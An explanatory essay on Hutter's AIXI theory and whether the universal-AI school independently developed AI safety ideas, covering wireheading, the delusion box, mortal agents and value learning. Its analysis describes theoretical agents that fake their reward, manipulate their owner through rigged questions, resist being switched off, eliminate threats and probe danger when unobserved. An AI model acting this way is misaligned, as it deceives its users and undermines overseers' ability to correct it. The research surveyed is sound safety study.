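# Universal AI and the origins of AI safety ideas: is the AIXI school a third lineage?

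## What universal AI is, and what a separate lineage would mean

Universal artificial intelligence, or universal AI, is a mathematical theory of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter, a German physicist and computer scientist, set out the agent, now called AIXI, in 2000. No computer can carry out the calculation that picks AIXI's actions, so it is a definition rather than a program. Researchers use it to work out what a machine would do if it learned and planned as well as mathematics allows. Some have also used it to study AI safety, the field concerned with how advanced AI might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. For example, they have proved theorems about agents that tamper with their own reward and about agents that people can safely interrupt. Other communities discussed the same dangers during the same years, in essays, on mailing lists and in machine learning papers. Judging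 whether the theorists reached these ideas on their own requires knowing some of the theory.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, sends back an observation and a number called the reward. The agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a game in which a player guesses whether two tossed coins will land with zero, one or two heads, and earns a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, but if the coins are biased, a good learner notices after some rounds and changes its guess. The agent can learn to play without anyone explaining the game. The method has roots in Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner's experiments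 on how animals respond to reward and punishment (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*). Companies now use it to train language models.

### The universal prior

An agent that already knows how its environment works only has to plan, but an agent that must learn this has a harder problem, because more than one explanation always fits its experience so far. Legg and Hutter give the example of an intelligence test question that asks for the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the sequence for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. People answer 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, a preference philosophers call Occam's razor.

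In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned that preference into a formula. It treats every possible explanation as a computer program that outputs the data. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2 to the power of −ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. (This is also the chance of typing out that program by flipping a fair coin for each bit.) The formula then drops the programs that contradict the data. This rule is the universal prior. It keeps every explanation that still fits, but gives far more weight to short ones. The length of the shortest program that outputs a given string is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. A trillion zeros have a low complexity, since a short loop prints them, while a trillion coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself.

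### AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. Its forecasts change nothing in what it sees next, as with an astronomer who predicts the path of a planet. Hutter wanted an agent that acts, so he joined the universal prior to sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions when the probabilities are known. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the result in one line:

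$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here k is the current cycle, m is the last cycle of the agent's life, and a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and q is a program for it that represents one possible environment. Given the agent's actions, q outputs observations and rewards. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs whose output matches a particular sequence. The total is the weight that the universal prior gives that sequence. Since each sequence begins with what the agent has already seen, a program whose output doesn't match that history contributes nothing. AIXI has no learning rule beyond excluding these programs.

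The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the end. Multiplying that total by the weight and summing over possible outcomes gives a plan's expected reward, up to a constant that is the same for every action. Each "max" is a choice the agent will make, and each sum to the left of the brackets averages over replies it cannot choose. The maxes and sums alternate because a later choice can depend on what the agent has learned by then. The "arg max" picks the first action of the best plan. AIXI takes that action, receives the reply, and repeats the calculation.

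Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define AIXI more compactly. They combine all the environments in a class into one weighted mixture, and AIXI is the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that does best in it.

Suppose only two programs still fit the agent's history, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each by the total of 5/32 gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The agent has one cycle left and two actions to choose from.

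| | 3-bit program | 5-bit program | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Action A pays | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40 |
| Action B pays | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 |

AIXI chooses A. If an observation then rules out the 3-bit program, the other program's probability rises to 1, so A is worth nothing and AIXI switches to B.

With two cycles left and the same rewards in both, the agent can tell from its first reward which program is running. If it starts with A and then uses that knowledge to choose, it gets 0.5 + 0.5 in one environment and 0 + 1 in the other, so its expected total is 1.0. Starting with B gives an expected total of 0.96. An agent that committed in advance to A in both cycles would expect only 0.80. AIXI therefore explores when what it learns is likely to increase its total reward, and it needs no bonus for curiosity.

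The example also shows a weakness, because program lengths depend on the programming language, that is, on the choice of U. If the second program took 4 bits instead of 5, the probabilities would be 2/3 and 1/3, and B would win by 0.47 to 0.33. The usual defence is that any universal computer can imitate any other with an interpreter of fixed length, so with enough data the choice stops mattering. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Hutter and Legg, accepts that this holds in the limit but allows that the choice may matter in practice.

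### Why no computer can run it

The last sum in the formula covers infinitely many programs. To determine which ones belong in it, a computer would have to work out what each program outputs. Some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever stop. The weights are therefore uncomputable. A computer can approach them from below by running more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that matches, but it can never determine how much is still missing. Even with the exact weights, searching every possible future up to the end of the agent's life would take far too long.

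The first AIXI paper, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, also describes a reduced agent that considers only programs below a fixed length and gives each a fixed time per cycle. That agent is computable but useless in practice, because the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length allowed. By 2011, a looser approximation had learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a large model to predict text can be seen as a limited approximation of universal prediction, though they concede that universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

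### A score for intelligence

Legg was Hutter's doctoral student in Switzerland and later co-founded DeepMind. With Hutter he turned the theory into a measure of intelligence. They had collected dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to one sentence: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

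The agent is π, and μ is an environment from E, the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. An agent's score is its average performance over all these environments, weighted toward the simpler ones. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it is superb in one fairly complex environment and helpless in nearly all the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward would score higher. AIXI has the highest possible score because Hutter and Legg built the measure from AIXI's equations.

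"Best" here means best on average under the prior, so AIXI can do badly in a particular world. Legg and Hutter describe a man who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Answering yes wins the note, and any intelligent player has learned to say yes by the thirteenth round. In that round the man shoots players who say yes, so a less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might survive.

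Critics have objected to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. Genewein and colleagues report a related objection, that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for systems that have to work in this one, and reply that any narrower set of worlds would introduce strong assumptions of its own. These objections also matter for safety theorems, because a result about AIXI holds under AIXI's prior and may not apply to a real system that learns differently.

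### Why an ideal agent raises safety questions

AIXI maximises the numerical reward it receives, whatever that number was meant to represent. The reward signal reaches an agent through its reward channel, which could be a wire, a cell in a computer's memory, or a person with a button. An agent that took control of this channel could give itself the top reward in every cycle and ignore the task the reward was meant to encourage. This is called wireheading, a word that recalls experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode.

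Hutter's 2012 survey lists questions about how a robot with AIXI for a brain would behave. One is whether it would take drugs, in the sense of hacking its reward system. Hutter thought it probably wouldn't, because an addict's early death would leave little reward in the long run, but he pointed readers to a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who had modelled an agent with a device for rewriting its own observations. He left open whether the robot would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) are more pessimistic in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where they write that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it. In 2012, Hutter claimed that the theory could settle such questions because one can prove theorems about a completely defined agent.

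### The school and its neighbours

A small school of researchers develops this theory. Hutter worked at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland, then at the Australian National University in Canberra, and moved to DeepMind in London in 2019, according to his *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*. Legg was his student in Switzerland, and Jan Leike and Tom Everitt were his students in Australia. Michael Cohen has written several of the later safety papers with Hutter. Ring and Orseau worked closely with the group but were never Hutter's students.

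The AIXI school is about a decade older than effective altruism, at least under that name, so it can't have begun as an offshoot of it. Hutter sent out the first AIXI paper in April 2000. The name "effective altruism", for the movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and later became a large funder of AI safety work, dates from 2011. The school is the same age as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). LessWrong, the website where much of the discussion around Yudkowsky's ideas took place, opened in 2009. The school's safety ideas may still owe something to Yudkowsky's circle, because the two developed over the same years and the safety theorems came about ten years after AIXI.

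In its early years, the school's audience was largely outside universities. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) wrote that AIXI was not widely known among academics but had caught the imagination of people interested in artificial general intelligence (machines with broad, human-like abilities). Some of those people also read Yudkowsky.

### Four tests for a third lineage

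A lineage here is a chain of people and texts through which we can show that an idea passed. AI safety has two familiar candidates. One is rationalist and effective altruist writing, which includes the work of effective altruists and the essays and debates of Yudkowsky and others on the mailing list SL4, the blog Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The other is mainstream machine learning, where researchers met some of the same problems while training real systems. Universal AI may be a third lineage, but the school may instead have been intertwined with one or both of the others, or ideas may have flowed in only one direction.

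| Evidence | If the school was separate | If it was intertwined | If influence ran one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote an idea down first | Each side has its own early version and neither builds on the other's | Early versions appear on both sides, and each builds on the last | One side has the early versions and the other side's come later |
| Documented contact | No letters, meetings or citations before the main papers | Contact before the main papers, with citations in both directions | Contact before the main papers, with citations and thanks in one direction |
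| People and money | Different authors, employers and funders | The same people write for both sides and the same funders pay both | People or money cross over, and the receiving side then changes its subject |
| Concepts the results need | The school can state its questions and prove its theorems in its own terms | Results on each side use concepts from the other | One side's results need the other's concepts, and the reverse does not hold |

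None of these is decisive alone. An early date does not prove influence, because both sides may have drawn on something older. I. J. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Solomonoff, whose prior is half of AIXI, wrote about runaway self-improvement in AI in 1985, so anyone in 2000 could have read both. It also matters what counts as the same idea. A theorem that states when a reward-driven machine would seize its reward is a different achievement from an email remarking that it would, and the two may come from different people.

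Contact can explain an idea only if it came first. GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, lists posts about AIXI from 2012 onwards, including a video tutorial by the safety researcher Paul Christiano and a 2016 proposal by Stuart Armstrong for making AIXI accept correction. These show that rationalist writers knew the theory well, but they are too late to show where Ring and Orseau got their idea in 2011. Hutter's website keeps *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a page of mailing-list comments that praise AIXI and complain about its running time. This is even weaker evidence because the comments are undated. They are also unsigned and don't mention safety.

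Funding needs the same care. According to Hutter's 2012 survey, the universal intelligence measure received an award from SIAI. A prize for finished work shows esteem and perhaps acquaintance, but only money that arrives before the work can have shaped it. Shared people are harder to interpret, since one person can belong to two groups at once. ML Anthology's *Legg, Shane* lists a 2017 paper on corrupted reward that Legg published with Everitt, Orseau and Victoria Krakovna, and another from that year on learning from human preferences with Christiano, Leike and Dario Amodei. The second could be evidence that the school influenced machine learning or that machine learning influenced the school, depending on where its ideas came from.

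The test of concepts has to distinguish a proof from the question that prompted it. A proof about AIXI may use only Solomonoff's prior and standard decision theory, even if the worry behind it came from an essay. For example, AIXI Labs, a non-profit that Cole Wyeth founded with Hutter as research director, aims to build agents closer to "ideal corrigibility", roughly a willingness to let people correct or stop the agent. MIRI's researchers brought the word "corrigibility" into the field, but the mathematics behind the plan comes from Cohen's work on cautious versions of AIXI. Machine learning raises a different difficulty. The AIXI school took its basic framework of actions, observations and rewards from reinforcement learning, so finding that framework in a safety theorem proves little about where the safety idea came from.

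## The delusion box and mortal agents

In Hutter's theory, AIXI cannot alter the observations it receives, and nothing in its environment can damage the program that chooses its actions. In 2011 Mark Ring, then at IDSIA, and Laurent Orseau, at AgroParisTech in Paris, dropped both assumptions in two papers that open the proceedings of that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, they let an AIXI-like agent rewrite its own code. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) let the agent rewrite its observations as well, and then let the environment rewrite the agent. Yudkowsky had already argued informally that AIXI would seize its reward. Ring and Orseau modeled this formally, using Hutter's framework and one new function.

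### Four agents from one formula

Their starting point is a general agent that has AIXI's structure but can pursue things other than reward. It has a prior ρ over computable environments, a utility function u that assigns a number to each history of actions and observations, and a horizon function w that sets how much each future cycle counts. Two equations define its behaviour:

$$v_t(ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

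$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a}v_t(ha)$$

Here h is a history, |h| is its length and t is the current cycle. The first equation averages over the observations that might follow action a, and the second adds a history's own weighted utility to the value of the best next action. Together, the equations are the alternating sums and maxes of AIXI's formula, written one step at a time. Using reward as the utility and the universal prior as ρ gives AIXI.

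Ring and Orseau then define four agents that differ only in u and w.

| Agent | Utility | Future cycles that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking (reinforcement learning) | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | The next m cycles, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 in the cycle when its observations show the goal reached, otherwise 0 | All of them, with the weight halving for each cycle of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted its latest observation, otherwise 0 | The next m cycles, equally |
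| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the total weight of the environments that still fit its history | Only the cycle m steps ahead |

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility rises whenever an observation rules out some of the environments it had considered possible, because their weight drops out of the total. The agent values only its utility at one distant cycle, so it tries to know as much as possible by then, even if that means learning slowly at first.

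### The box

Designers of utility functions often leave shortcuts open, and wireheading is a drastic one. Ring and Orseau give a milder example, in which a robot earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. Its designers hope this will make it explore, but it soon discovers that driving in circles satisfies both conditions.

The delusion box stands for any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs. Ring and Orseau split the world into an inner environment, where the task is, and a box that sits between that environment and the agent's senses. Every action has two parts, one that goes to the inner environment and a short program for the box to run. The inner environment produces an observation, the box applies the program to it, and the agent receives the result. At the start, the program leaves observations unchanged. The agent isn't told about the box and has to discover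 it by experience, like everything else.

### When the reward-seeking agent uses the box

The reward-seeking agent's reward is part of its observation, so its best program for the box is one that replaces that number with 1, the maximum. The only question is how sure the agent must be that the box exists.

Call that probability P(DB), and let r̄ be the average reward per cycle that the agent expects from honest work in a world with a box. If it programs the box and the box exists, it gets 1 per cycle. If there is no box, it gets at least 0. The value of trying is therefore at least P(DB). If it works honestly, it gets r̄ in worlds with a box, and at most 1 in worlds without one, so the value of honest work is at most P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)). Trying the box is certain to be better once

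$$P(DB) > P(DB)\,\bar r + 1 - P(DB)$$

Collecting the P(DB) terms on the left gives P(DB) · (2 − r̄) > 1, or

$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

| Average honest reward r̄ | Probability at which the agent must use the box |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |

An agent that already gets high reward needs more certainty about the delusion box before using it. But unless it already gets the maximum reward without the box, enough confidence will always make it switch.

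The thresholds are upper limits because the derivation uses assumptions unfavorable to the box. It assumes that, if no box exists, trying to use one might earn no reward while ordinary work might earn the maximum. If the attempt instead loses no reward, an agent without a box still collects r̄ from its ordinary action. Trying is then worth P(DB) + (1 − P(DB)) · r̄, which is greater than r̄ whenever P(DB) is above zero.

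The argument is weaker on how the agent becomes confident. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to make P(DB) as high as the argument needs, but AIXI doesn't always explore that much. Orseau noted the same year, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), that AIXI can settle into suboptimal behaviour in some situations. An AIXI that never found the box might keep working without it, but ignorance of the box isn't a reliable safeguard.

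### Goals and predictions

A goal-seeking agent has no reward to fake, but it judges from its observations whether it has reached its goal, and the box can fake those observations. Its utility halves with every cycle of delay, so it uses the box when faking is faster. If the shortest convincing string of observations is s cycles long and honest success takes l cycles, the agent uses the box no later than when P(DB) exceeds 2 to the power of s − l. This threshold falls as honest success takes longer, so the agent cheats most readily on long, difficult projects. For a goal that takes ten cycles to reach and three to fake, the threshold is 1/128, or less than 1%.

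The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each correct forecast, so it scores lower in a complicated world. A predictor that uses these priors makes roughly −log₂ρ(q) errors before it has learned an environment q, or about 1,000 if q has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. It makes far fewer errors before it is convinced that the world has a box of some kind, because the weights of all the environments with boxes add up. If they hold a sixteenth of the total weight, about four errors are enough. The agent then programs the box to send it a perfectly predictable sequence, such as endless zeros, and never needs to learn the rest of the environment.

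Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a drug user, except that the agent can still reason. It can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation unchanged, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see and so lose sight of their real surroundings. In 2012, Hutter doubted that AIXI would drug itself, because addicts die young. Ring and Orseau's comparison weakens that argument, because a reward-seeking agent that has taken over its reward can still watch for danger.

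### Why the knowledge-seeking agent abstains

In every environment that contains a delusion box, the agent sees exactly what it programmed the box to show, so no program it sends can help it tell these environments apart.

Suppose three environments with a box remain possible, with weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the last is the true one. However long the agent observes the box's output, all three remain possible and its utility stays at −7/16. Observing the inner environment can rule out the two false candidates and raise its utility to −1/16. Using the box would only hide that information, so the agent leaves it alone. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau explained that an agent can't introduce new knowledge into the world for itself, because it already knows what it would introduce. He said knowledge-seeking might be the only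 non-trivial utility function with this property, though he wasn't completely sure.

Ring and Orseau argue only that the optimal version of the agent, which knows the true environment in advance, "will not consistently use" the box, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They call their results "statements" and "arguments" throughout and say that they give proofs where they can. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who wrote one of the main replies, judged the arguments about the box to be formally written but not complete proofs. He also observed that the arguments don't depend on AIXI's particular prior. They apply to any agent of this general form, so the standard objection that Solomonoff's weights are arbitrary has little force here.

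The paper also gave rationalist writers the term "delusion box". LessWrong's community wiki entry on the term credits it to Ring and Orseau and concludes that many simple agents would sabotage their own source of information.

### The Simpleton Gambit

The agents described so far have nothing to lose by deluding themselves, because they cannot die. The companion paper on self-modification introduces agents that can. The agent's action can include a new version of its own program, which the environment can read but not change. The agent adopts the program that it expects to yield the most utility. Ring and Orseau call such an agent mortal because it can turn itself into something that no longer optimises its utility function.

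The central thought experiment in the companion paper is the Simpleton Gambit. The world offers the agent more reward than it could get otherwise if it turns itself into a simpleton that can only repeat one default action. *Simpleton Gambit*, a LessWrong wiki entry, explains that an agent that maximises utility accepts because the offer leads to the highest utility available. If the agent has misjudged the world and the offer isn't real, it gets a very low payoff and cannot recover.

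The offer works because the environment can read the agent's code. The agent's rewards can therefore depend on its code as well as its actions, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning. People make machines a similar offer whenever they reward a company for shipping a simpler or more obedient program, though a computable agent might not foresee the offer.

### When the world can rewrite the agent

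The second half of *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* lets the environment modify the agent's code too. The code now sits in the inner environment, where accidents or other agents can change it, and an infinitely fast computer outside the world runs whatever code is there. The agent's action has three parts: a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action, and a proposed next version of its own code. The environment returns an observation and the code that will run next.

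The agent's calculation has to change accordingly:

$$v_t(h,a)=\sum_{o=\langle o'',c\rangle}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\big[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t(h',c(h'))\,\big],\qquad h'=hao$$

In this formula, o″ is the ordinary part of the observation, c is the code that comes back, and h′ is the history extended by one cycle. The important difference from the earlier equations is that this one has no "max". An immortal agent can count on choosing the best action in the next cycle, but a mortal agent has to plan around c(h′), the action that the code then in place will output, and that code may be bad.

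As a baseline for the other agents, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 in each cycle in which its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. It explores the world to some extent, because knowing about dangers helps it avoid them, but it can also become timid. For example, an environment might delete the agent for one cycle whenever it takes action 0. Once the agent gives this possibility enough weight, it will never take action 0 again, so it won't find out if the danger later disappears.

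They then show that the optimal reward-seeking agent is the survival agent under three conditions: its code can only ever be the original or a simpleton, the simpleton always sets the box to deliver a reward of 0, and the agent can still see the true state of the world while it fakes its reward. While the original code is running, the agent uses the box to give itself a reward of 1, so reward is 1 exactly when the code is intact. This is the survival agent's utility function, and the two agents have the same horizon, so they make the same choices. The task the reward was supposed to encourage no longer affects those choices.

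This equivalence holds strictly only for the versions of the agents that know their environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to behave similarly and become identical in the limit. They also suggest that the result has a more general meaning for real reward-seeking agents with access to a delusion box.

How general this result is depends on what happens after the agent loses its code. If the replacement program left the box set to a reward of 1, the original agent would calculate that it lost nothing by being overwritten, so it would have no reason to defend itself. This resembles the Simpleton Gambit, in which the same kind of agent gives up its mind for a high enough reward. The two papers therefore show that a reward-seeker protects its code when losing it would end the supply of reward, not that it values its own existence. In practice, losing the code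 would often end the supply, because people who found a machine feeding itself maximum reward would probably want to switch the supply off.

The other agents are harder to classify. A mortal goal-seeker may need to watch the world to stay alive, which conflicts with using the box to blind itself. Ring and Orseau think it would either pursue its real goal or first look for a safe place to use the box, which it might make safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. The prediction-seeker faces a similar dilemma, because learning about dangers means making errors. The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code to keep learning, but an agent can survive without learning anything, so they argue that it can't be reduced to a survival agent. They conclude that the knowledge-seeker may be the best design for an artificial general intelligence.

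In 2012 Orseau and Ring extended the approach to environments that can modify an agent's memory, one of the steps towards a theory of embedded agents.

### Noise and people

Orseau's 2011 *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proves that, for a class of horizon functions, a knowledge-seeking agent eventually behaves optimally. But Orseau told Muehlhauser that the agent works only in deterministic environments, where the same actions always lead to the same results. In a world with real randomness, it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. Orseau conceded that one could well call this self-delusion.

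With Tor Lattimore and Hutter, he developed a version for all computable environments with randomness. As Leike and Hutter explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the older, entropy-seeking agent values observations it can't predict, while the newer, information-seeking agent values observations that change its beliefs about which environment it is in. If a screen shows a fair coin toss every second, the entropy-seeker gains one bit a second for as long as it watches, because it can't predict the tosses. The information-seeker learns from them only until it is sure the coin is fair, and then moves on.

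This corrects the kind of evidence the agent seeks but doesn't make it care about people. They appear in its utility function only as parts of the environment that it could learn about. If wrecking a city would rule out more hypotheses than watching it, wrecking it has the higher utility. The agent would also resist being switched off, because a modified or deleted program learns nothing. Ring and Orseau are right that it behaves "as expected", by which they mean that its actions match its utility function, but this doesn't show that anyone would want that utility function.

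Orseau presented the agent's independence as an advantage, since it needs no teacher to define its tasks. But a teacher's reward, though flawed, is also how people tell a machine what they want, and an agent without one has no channel for such instructions. Constant exploration is a further risk. In the interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, Christian, who wrote a book on the subject, stresses that researchers should look at how an agent behaves throughout learning and not only at the finished policy. Children make real mistakes while they learn, he says, and can hurt others. A knowledge-seeking agent spends its entire life learning, so it carries this risk for as long as it runs.

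### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey offered a different remedy in the same conference volume. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), he starts from I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and argues that if machines repeatedly improve themselves, the future of human values depends on their goals. He shared this concern with Yudkowsky's circle. A reinforcement learner's goal is to maximise expected reward, whatever its designers had in mind, so he concludes that the design is unsuitable. Ring and Orseau's argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, since any reward-seeker competent enough to find the delusion box would be tempted to use it.

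Dewey's alternative is an agent that is unsure what its utility function should be. It begins with a pool of candidates, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities from experience. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* describes how it chooses. The agent considers each possible future history, scores it with every candidate, and weights each score by the probability the candidate would have if that history came to pass. In symbols, the value of an action a after a history h is

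$$\sum_{h'}P(h'\mid h,a)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h')\,U(h')$$

where h′ is a complete future history and U is a candidate utility function. The post uses the example of a drone that is bringing its owner a sandwich, either at work or at home. Suppose the drone thinks each is equally likely to be what the owner wants. Flying straight to either place has an expected utility of 0.5. If it can ask first and then deliver to the right place, the expected utility is 1. Uncertainty about its values gives it a reason to consult people, which no agent in Ring and Orseau's paper has.

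But the probabilities in the inner sum depend on the future history, which the drone can influence. Suppose that in bad weather only six in ten flights to the office succeed, while flights home always do. An honest question is now worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. If the drone can phrase the question so that the owner always answers "home", and its rule treats that answer as proof, a rigged question is worth 1, so the drone would manipulate its owner to get an easier job.

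A better rule would give no weight to an answer that the drone had engineered, so the drone would gain nothing by rigging it. Dewey's design therefore moves the difficulty into P(U | h′), the rule for what counts as evidence about values, which somebody has to write correctly in advance. They also have to choose the candidate utility functions carefully, because the agent can use a delusion box to satisfy any that depend only on observations. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out conditions under which agents that learn their values will try to steer the learning process, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

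### Hibbard's model-based utility

Hibbard thought the fault lay in computing utility from observations. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he proposes that the agent instead first infer a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, and then compute utility from the state of the world according to that model. He explains the idea with his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are, not what he can see at the moment. A device that showed him pictures of happy dogs would only make him worse at looking after them.

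Formally, the agent picks the single most probable program q₀ as its model. If z stands for a possible history of the model's hidden states, the utility of a history h is

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

Since the agent can't see z directly, it averages over the possibilities. To score well, it has to keep observing so that it can learn which one is true.

Hibbard supports the proposal with two small worked examples. In the simpler one, the world contains a switch that keeps its position for four cycles and then takes a random new one. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next position. It can watch the switch or use a delusion box to overwrite what it sees. If it watches, it is right in three cycles out of four and half the time in the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. With the box on, it soon loses track and averages 0.5, so it leaves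 the box off. In the other example, the agent has to infer a variable it never sees from two it does see, in a world that departs from its usual pattern 1% of the time. The box would again hide the information the agent needs.

These results don't contradict Ring and Orseau, whose reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents have utilities that depend only on observations. Hibbard's agent also takes its own actions into account, so it knows when it has tampered with the picture. He acknowledges several limits:

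- Two examples are not a proof about a whole class of agents.
- The argument relies on randomness. In a deterministic world an agent with a perfect model has no further need to look, so it places no extra value on continued observation.
- The designer must describe what matters before the agent has learned its model. A utility function such as "1 when John Smith is healthy" works only if the agent's model contains something that matches "John Smith" and "healthy", and it may contain no match.

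Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he adds that the agent needs an accurate model, but he considers this a minor objection because a bad model causes simpler disasters first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

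Everitt and Hutter tested the central claim in an appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They confirmed that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the inner state of the world and not on the delusion. But a utility function defined over states of the world can also value the agent's own reward signal. The best possible state is then one in which a delusion holds the reward at 1, and an agent with an accurate model knowingly seeks it out. Hibbard replied privately that his functions were different in spirit from the ones they had defined. The appendix still shows that computing utility from a model isn't sufficient. The designer also has to ensure that the utility function doesn't value the reward signal, which means specifying the task itself.

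Hibbard also argued that his agent would not change its utility function to one that made delusion attractive, because it judges any change by its current utility function, and a successor with different aims would usually do worse by that standard. To break ties, he added a rule that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that Hibbard had shown only that an optimal agent can choose not to modify itself, and they strengthened the result. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a change and judges the future by its current utility function.

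Hibbard's proof also assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. This excludes the Simpleton Gambit, which depends on reading the program, and the mortal agents, whose problems arise because the environment can write to it. Hibbard accepted that no real machine has this protection. He wrote that an agent has to run on physical hardware and may be unable to stop others from corrupting it.

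## The dispute over whether AIXI can model itself

AIXI's formula, like Hibbard's proof, assumes that nothing in the environment can change the agent's program. Writers at MIRI therefore argued that AIXI can't understand that something might destroy, repair or upgrade it. They call AIXI Cartesian, after the philosopher René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but isn't inside the game. An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the environment it acts on.

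### The anvil

*The Problem with AIXI*, a LessWrong dialogue, sets out the objection through two characters. Rob speaks for the dialogue's author and for Yudkowsky, and Xia is an invented defender of AIXI.

Their main example is a robot, run by AIXI or a computable approximation of it, that lifts an anvil above its own head. The robot may know a great deal about anvils, and may even correctly predict the readings of a sensor on its own memory cells. But each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that receives actions and sends back observations, and none of them contains the process that picks the actions. Rob argues that AIXI will therefore expect to go on observing and choosing after the anvil lands. Repairs and upgrades raise the same difficulty, because AIXI can't represent that a change to its memory would change its later decisions.

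Xia first argues that people could train the robot to avoid danger by lowering its reward a little whenever it lifts an anvil or nears a volcano. It would learn to keep away without understanding death. Rob replies that the robot would learn only what its programmers think is deadly, and they may be wrong. It would also learn to fear only a small penalty, so if it suspects there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, it may still jump to find out. And it may notice that the penalties come only when someone's hand is near a button, and test the cliff edge when nobody is watching.

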